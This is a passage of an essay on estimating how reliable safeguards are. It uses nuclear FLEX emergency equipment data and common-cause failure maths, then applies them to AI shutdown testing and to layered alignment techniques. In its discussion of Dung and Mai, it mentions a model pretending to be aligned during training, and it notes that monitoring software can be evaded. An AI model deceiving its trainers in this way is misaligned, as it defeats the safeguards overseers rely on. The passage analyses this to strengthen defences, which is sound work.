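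In *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015), NRC staff criticised both figures. They found no analysis or data behind the 10%. The 1% follows if two sets each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, but the proposal didn't consider that a single cause could disable both. The staff thought a simple method might be good enough for limited purposes, such as judging how serious an inspection finding was, but they wanted much more evidence before owners used it to change a plant's licence.

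Their most important objection for AI was that the proposal treated extreme weather as a coincidence that would rarely happen when a plant needed the equipment. That may be reasonable if a fault inside the plant causes the blackout, but a storm or flood that causes a blackout can also block the roads and endanger the crew.

This could affect S too, since the largest disasters may be the most likely to disable it. Suppose half of all disasters would kill 500,000 people and the other half 1,500,000, so that the average is still 1,000,000. If S halves the toll when it works, and works 60% of the time in both kinds, it prevents 6,000 expected deaths a year. If it works 90% of the time in the smaller disasters and 30% in the larger ones, it prevents 4,500, although its average reliability is still 60%.

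In 2016, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published guidance called NEI 16-06. *Risk Reduction by Means of FLEX Strategies in Pressurized Water Reactors* (Courtin, Queral and García-Herranz, 2023) describes it as an approach, with examples, to crediting portable equipment when permanent equipment is lost. The paper also reports that the NRC has since added FLEX to all 71 of its plant risk models. The disagreement was therefore more about how much credit the evidence could support than about whether the equipment deserved any.

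In the NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020), auditors examined the industry's first draft of reliability data and found no agreed definition of a failure. Some tests had counted as successful starts because battery charging cables were available, though the cables might not be there in an emergency. Engines had probably run without a full load in some tests, which can hide faults, and analysts might have counted some starts twice. The draft also left out failures with a shared cause. The auditors still thought the data would provide a "robust basis" for estimates if the owners fixed these problems.

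A later version covered 99 plants. In *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data*, Linthicum and Powell reported that portable diesel generators failed to start about 4% of the time. The estimated chance of failing during a 24-hour run was about 25% for generators and 37% for diesel pumps. Linthicum and Powell called the running failures higher than expected and attributed them to a small number of failures in very few hours of operation. The equipment rarely runs for more than an hour in tests, so the 24-hour figures are extrapolations. They may also include early defects that owners have since fixed.

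Xing and colleagues asked six experts, three from the NRC and three from industry, to estimate human error in two blackout scenarios. One had no external hazard, and in the other a hazard had knocked out the plant's power. The experts' median estimates for a portable generator were as follows.

| Task | Chance of error, no external hazard | Chance of error, external hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the generator into place | 5.7% | 14% |
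| Connecting it | 8.8% | 16% |
| Operating it | 5.2% | 12% |

If errors in the three tasks are independent, the crew fails about 18% of the time without a hazard and 36% of the time with one. The industry's 10% estimate was therefore optimistic by the experts' standards. If we also include the chance that the generator itself fails to start or run for a day, the generator works about 60% of the time without a hazard and a little under half the time with one.

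This is only a rough calculation for one generator with no spare. The experts disagreed widely, with estimates for moving the generator in a hazard ranging from about 4% to 52%. They also assumed the crew had enough time, and worried that staff might go six or seven years between training sessions. Xing and colleagues note that plants improved their programmes after the experts met in 2018, and that a later study found people more reliable. But the calculation shows that 60% is not too pessimistic a figure for emergency equipment, even in an industry with trained crews and written procedures.

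An AI developer could make the same mistakes when estimating how reliable an emergency shutdown is. It might test the shutdown on a quiet afternoon with the right engineer on duty, or on a few idle agents instead of thousands working at full speed. A better test would include missing staff, a damaged network and agents that keep restarting one another. The developer should also decide what counts as a failure before running the test.

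### Failures with a shared cause

A spare generator is much less useful if the same flood can ruin it and the main one. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this point to alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. If a disaster requires ten safety techniques to fail at once, and each fails 10% of the time independently, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

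Most real cases would be somewhere in between. Engineers often assume that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If each of n safeguards fails with a small probability f, the chance that they all fail is roughly

βf + ((1 − β)f)ⁿ

Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time (f) and a shared cause accounts for 10% of those failures (β). Two safeguards then fail together about 1.8% of the time, and ten about 1%. The last eight have little effect because none of them helps against the shared cause. The chance that all ten fail is 100 million times higher than if their failures were independent.

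Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap to adopt: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, one of which is that the model pretends to be aligned during training. A company that used all three might look well protected but have little protection against such a model.

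Other techniques complement one another better. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and changes patterns inside a model. Together they would address most of the seven conditions. But both, like all but one of the techniques studied, depend on the model's training carrying over safely to new situations.

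These comparisons are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their table is also inconsistent with their text on some entries, such as whether deceptive models could defeat iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve. Two techniques that share a weakness in theory won't necessarily fail at the same time. The analysis can suggest where to look for shared causes of failure, but it can't supply a value for β.

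They advise favoring techniques with different weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a new safeguard fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the new safeguard instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing one, that chance is 3%, so the less reliable safeguard is the better addition.

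This seems to help the case for damage-limiting measures. Dung and Mai considered only techniques that work through a model's training or design, but they expect very different approaches to be valuable in a layered defence. A model that deceives its trainers doesn't damage a vaccine stockpile by doing so. But some causes of failure could affect both kinds of measure. One of the seven conditions is an unwillingness to pay for safety, and a government that neglected AI testing to save money might also neglect its stockpile.

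Shared causes also change what S adds to P. Suppose S works in 60% of the disasters that would happen without P, and P prevents half of those disasters. The benefit S adds then depends on how often it works in the disasters that P fails to prevent.

| Disasters that P prevents | How often S works in the rest | Expected deaths with both | Deaths averted by adding S to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those S couldn't have limited | 100% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
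| An even mix | 60% | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Only those S would have limited | 20% | 9,000 | 1,000 |

S is 60% reliable on its own in every row, but its credit as an addition to P varies fivefold. The last row could occur if both measures relied on the same monitoring software, since an attack that the software missed would get past both. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to leave out such dependencies. They suggest tools such as Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of each event depends on others. A simpler start would be to ask what P's remaining failures have in common and whether S would work in those cases.

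### P and S compared

The final table assumes that P always works and that S, when it works, halves the toll of any disaster P does not prevent. The last row also assumes that S never fails. If S worked 60% of the time alongside P and their failures were unrelated, the expected loss would be 7,000 deaths a year instead of 5,000.

| Measures in place | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least 100,000 deaths | Chance of at least 1,000,000 deaths | Mean deaths in the worst 1% of years |
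|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 2% | 2% | 1,000,000 |
| P | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| S | 10,000 | 2% | 0% | 500,000 |
| S, working 60% of the time | 14,000 | 2% | 0.8% | 900,000 |
| P and S | 5,000 | 1% | 0% | 500,000 |
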